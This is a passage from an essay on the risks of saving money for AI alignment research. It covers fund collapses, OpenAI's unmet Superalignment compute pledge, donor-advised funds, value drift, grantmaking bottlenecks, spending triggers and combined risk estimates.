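In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's money at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's. Within three weeks, his crypto exchange, FTX, was bankrupt. It had passed customers' deposits to his trading firm and couldn't repay customers who asked for their money back.

Cook and Corlouer had calculated that the movement's money was growing by 21% a year. Without Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, the same calculation gives about 7%, so most of the growth that made saving look attractive had come from the fortune lost in the collapse. A donor who puts a high return and a low risk of loss into the basic rule should therefore ask whether any one investment offers both.

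FTX's collapse also took up other funders' time. *New roles on my team* is by a grantmaker who started working on AI grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) just before the collapse. Rescue grants for projects that had relied on FTX's charitable fund soon became their full-time job, and normal work didn't resume until late January 2023.

Savings can also disappear without fraud. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and then started a hedge fund to invest in AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund collapsed in July and sold its portfolio to the trading firm Citadel. This happened even though AI was improving faster this year than most forecasters had expected, so an investor can be broadly right about the technology and still lose the money. The fund's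 money wasn't charitable, and by early August Aschenbrenner had made a new $400 million bet, but a foundation that loses its savings can't count on finding new investors.

Much of the money that people in AI safety hope for now depends on the share prices of a few companies. Olson expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those same companies. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reports that staff, some of them future donors, ask their wealth advisers in nearly every meeting how a bubble would affect their money, and that they are diversifying.

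Chen reported Claude's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading labs lose 80% of their value within two years, which is about a 5% chance per year. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and other established funders were heavily exposed to AI. One person told Chen that Anthropic employees seemed to think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, in which case moving into other shares wouldn't help much. The more hopeful reply was that money would matter less after a crash.

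If AI stalls, dangerous systems arrive later and everyone has longer to prepare, which could make alignment funding less valuable. But most of the field's donors would lose their money at the same time. If total funding falls by 80% and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, each remaining dollar does five times as much good as before. A dollar would be worth less than before the stall only if the stall's other effects cut its value to less than a fifth.

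Share prices can also crash while AI keeps improving. Chen's example was a government that shuts down Anthropic and favors a rival. Price competition could cause a crash across the whole industry by leaving the labs with very good models but no profits. The danger from AI would then be as close as ever, and a donor who had kept some cash would be one of the few who could still pay for work on reducing it.

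### Promises of computing

A lab that postpones its safety research can't save computing time for it, because unused chip hours are lost, just as a researcher's idle year is. The lab can only promise to allocate computing time to the research later.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. This was an early version of the plan to have AI do most of the research.

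In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. Outsiders had no usage figures to check this against, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

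The pledge was so vague that it would have been hard to enforce anyway. Kahn's sources said it was never clear whether the team would get the same amount of computing every year or very little at first and most of it in the last year. If most of it was due in the last year, OpenAI wouldn't have broken its word until the summer of 2027, although the team meant to use it no longer exists.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20% applied only to what it had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a fifth of what it has today will be little more than 1% of what it has in two years.

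Nobody stole anything or publicly changed the pledge. Most likely, other teams wanted the same chips and management thought they had a stronger claim. Competition for chips will probably be greater during an intelligence explosion, when an hour of computing is worth more to the lab than ever before.

### Donors who delay or change their minds

Individual donors make promises too, such as the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders that Pollard reports. So far, the co-founders still have most of that money. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, compare the coming donors with the billionaires who began signing the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to donate most of their fortunes. They call the signers' follow-through underwhelming and blame the system that new donors enter as much as the donors themselves.

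They expect most newly rich AI staff to open a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds the donor's gift until she recommends where it should go. She gets her tax deduction as soon as she puts her shares in, and she has no deadline for giving the money away. The companies that run the accounts usually earn fees on the money they hold, so they gain nothing when donors give it away. Americans have more than $300 billion in these accounts. In 2024 one provider, Fidelity Charitable, raised nearly $16 billion, more than any other charity in the country.

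Donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter of their money each year. At that rate, and without investment growth, 42% of a gift remains after three years. A private foundation that paid out only the legal minimum of 5% a year would have 86% left, so donor-advised funds on average pay out faster than foundations are required to. But a substantial part of that quarter goes to other donor-advised funds, and the average includes accounts that have paid out nothing for years. Allardice and Goldberg run GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which both benefit when donors give sooner, but their point about incentives is still good. A gift that arrives five years late can still help most causes, but it may be too late for alignment research.

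The money in a donor-advised fund has to go to charity eventually, but the donor can lose interest in alignment before then. Value drift, a gradual change in what a person or institution cares about, has ordinary causes such as age, marriage, new friends and heirs with their own ideas. Saving in AI shares adds another cause, because someone whose fortune rises with Anthropic's share price has a financial reason to doubt that AI development should slow down. The longer she holds the shares, the longer this incentive has to affect her views. Charities that hope for her money may also become reluctant to argue for things that would reduce it.

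A donor who saves money for alignment research may later decide to spend it on something else, and sometimes that is a good outcome. If she learns in 2028 that biosecurity needs the money more than alignment does, being able to move it is a benefit of having waited. The risk of non-use should include only the changes she would object to today, though it can be hard to tell in advance which those will be.

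Forethought mentions that donors can bind their future selves by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation whose constitution sets out its purpose. This protects the money if the donor's values drift, but the trustees' values can drift too. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that had funded it. His family had long since given up control, so he could do little else.

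A stricter constitution for a foundation makes its money less likely to go to the wrong purpose but more likely to become useless. Suppose a donor had set up a foundation in 2021 to pay only the salaries of human alignment researchers. Its trustees couldn't buy computing for AI agents today, even if they were sure the donor would have wanted them to. As a compromise, a donor could fix the aim, such as reducing the chance that people lose control of AI, and let the trustees choose the methods. Binding rules also keep the donor from correcting a mistake, so they make most sense for the part of her fortune that she is surest about.

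### A short period in which to spend

Even if the money survives and its owner still wants to spend it on alignment, she has to do so while AI labor is good enough to do the research and the research can still affect the outcome. If that period lasts 12 months, and she takes four months to realize it has begun, three to choose projects and two to set up the recipients, they will have three months left to work.

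Grantmaking is already slow. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and together they will probably direct more than $1 billion this year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to move about that much in AI grants from its main funder, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Even so, Coefficient Giving had to close an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for people to fill gaps that no good applicant had addressed. 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the field had received less than $5 billion in total from philanthropists by mid-2026.

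The donor in the earlier example, whose $1 billion had grown to $10 billion, wanted to spend it all in 18 months. The $10 billion is more than twice what everyone before her had given. If each grantmaker gave out money at this year's rate, she would need 200 to 400 grantmakers.

Manifund doubts that anyone can move quickly from small grants to enormous ones and still give well. New organizations need time to work out what to do and to earn outsiders' trust, and donors improve by reviewing how earlier grants turned out. AI systems could take over much of the paperwork and some of the evaluation. But in the test by Baig and colleagues, a leading model was much worse than human researchers at judging safety proposals, so for now a donor who scaled up quickly would be giving away large sums on weak judgment.

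She also needs access to the AI systems. A lab that builds an excellent AI researcher may keep it for its own use for a while before selling it, or may never sell it. If outsiders get each model six months late, they miss half of a 12-month period. A model that could do useful safety research six months ago may also not be good enough to study the systems the lab is running now.

Some companies offer access directly. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes grants that Thinking Machines Lab launched in August, worth up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This avoids the problem of secret models, since a company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It doesn't help researchers studying a model that only its developer can run.

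The price of computing could also rise, because every lab will want as many chips as it can get during an intelligence explosion. If a donor's AI shares rise tenfold while the price of a chip-hour rises fourfold, she can buy 2.5 times as many experiments. Experiments already made up most of the cost in METR's tests of AI agents, so the price of computing matters more to her than the falling price of AI labor. The best argument for keeping some AI shares is that they would probably rise for the same reason as the price of chips, whereas cash in this example would buy only a quarter as much computing.

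### Adding up the risks

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the donor loses her money, a 10% chance that she drifts away from her purpose and a 15% chance that it becomes too late for the research to help. If these risks are independent, the probability that her savings can still be used as she intended is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 69%, after one year and 33% after three. To break even after three years, savings that can still be used must do about 3.1 times as much good as they would today. The multiple is about 1.5 after one year and 6.5 after five.

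The 15% is the chance of missing the deadline, so including it here would count it twice for anyone who has already counted it separately. Without it, the three-year figure falls to 1.9. None of the three chances is based on data. The 10% chance of loss is about twice the yearly rate implied by Claude's estimate of a crash, and that crash would still leave a fifth of the money.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, though. If they tend to occur in the same circumstances, a donor's savings are more likely to survive than simply multiplying the chances of surviving each risk suggests, because she can't lose the same dollar twice. If one tends to occur when the other doesn't, her savings are less likely to survive than the multiplication suggests.

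The table shows how much difference this makes if the chance of drift stays at 10% and there are two equally likely futures. In every row, the first-year chances of loss and lateness still average 10% and 15%.

| Yearly chances of loss and lateness | Chance that savings are still useful after three years | Multiple needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% in both futures | 33% | 3.1 |
| 20% and 30% in one future, zero in the other | 43% | 2.3 |
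| 20% and zero in one future, zero and 30% in the other | 31% | 3.2 |

The last row seems closest to the case of someone who saves in AI shares, because the shares are most likely to crash if AI progress stalls, while the research is most likely to come too late if AI advances quickly. The second row would fit a disaster such as a war over Taiwan, if it destroyed the savings and left no time or opportunity for safety research.

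Returns depend on the same events, so each future has to be worked out separately before averaging. In the last row, suppose that savings grow tenfold if AI races ahead and don't grow at all if it stalls. Saving is then worth 1.4 times as much as giving now. Multiplying average growth (5.5-fold) by the 31% chance of getting through gives 1.7, which is too high because the tenfold growth comes in the future where the money is only 25% likely to be in time. Even the 1.4 figure doesn't allow for crowding out, which would also be worst in the future where AI shares have soared.

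### Reducing the risks

Diversifying reduces the risk of loss. A donor could sell enough AI shares to cover the alignment work she has committed to funding for the next few years, and keep the cash where a crash wouldn't affect it. She would give up some of the very high returns that MacAskill's argument relies on. Many AI employees can't sell their shares yet, but those who can would be reckless to let a fall in one company's shares end projects that have already begun.

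A spending rule limits drift and delay. She might commit to giving away at least 20% of the fund every year, four times the legal minimum for foundations. Money that has gone to good research is also safe from the other two risks. With $100 million and the original independent chances, saving everything for three years leaves an expected $33 million that is still useful. Giving away 20% of the remaining money at the start of each year, and the rest after three years, gets an expected $54 million to the research. These figures ignore investment growth. The rule could also lead her to fund weak projects in a year when there are few good ones, a problem she could reduce by allowing a missed payment to be carried over for up to one year.

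To reduce the risk of being late, a donor can agree in advance on a trigger for spending quickly. Outsiders must be able to observe the trigger, since the labs may keep their best evidence private, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found. For example, the donor could have the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues repeated every three months, with the latest agents answering unpublished alignment questions and researchers grading the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the agents' papers pass twice in a row, the fund releases a quarter of its money to projects on a list. A false alarm would then cost her at most a quarter of the fund. The test would be cheap for a large foundation, even including the computing for experiments and the graders' time. The agreement should also set a date when the fund starts spending regardless of the trigger, because a badly chosen test could otherwise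 keep the money unspent until it was useless.

A trigger saves little time if nobody knows what to do next. The donor can pay now for a list of prepared projects, each with a written question, the data it needs, a way of checking the answers and a person who has agreed to run it. She can also sign contracts for computing and access to models before prices rise. In the 12-month example, cutting the delay from nine months to three would give the recipients nine months to work instead of three. Preparation mainly reduces lateness, though small trial runs would also show her which projects weren't worth funding.

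If diversifying cut the yearly chance of loss from 10% to 2%, the multiple needed after three years would fall from 3.1 to 2.4. Cutting drift to 2%, or halving lateness, would have about the same effect. Doing all three would lower the multiple to 1.4.

A lab can make its promises easier to check, even though it can't diversify its computing or put it in a foundation. It could state what share of its current computing safety research will get each quarter, so that the amount grows with the company, and let an outside auditor publish how much the safety team used. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, any shortfall would have been public by the end of the year, when Sutskever and Leike were still there and could have asked for the rest.
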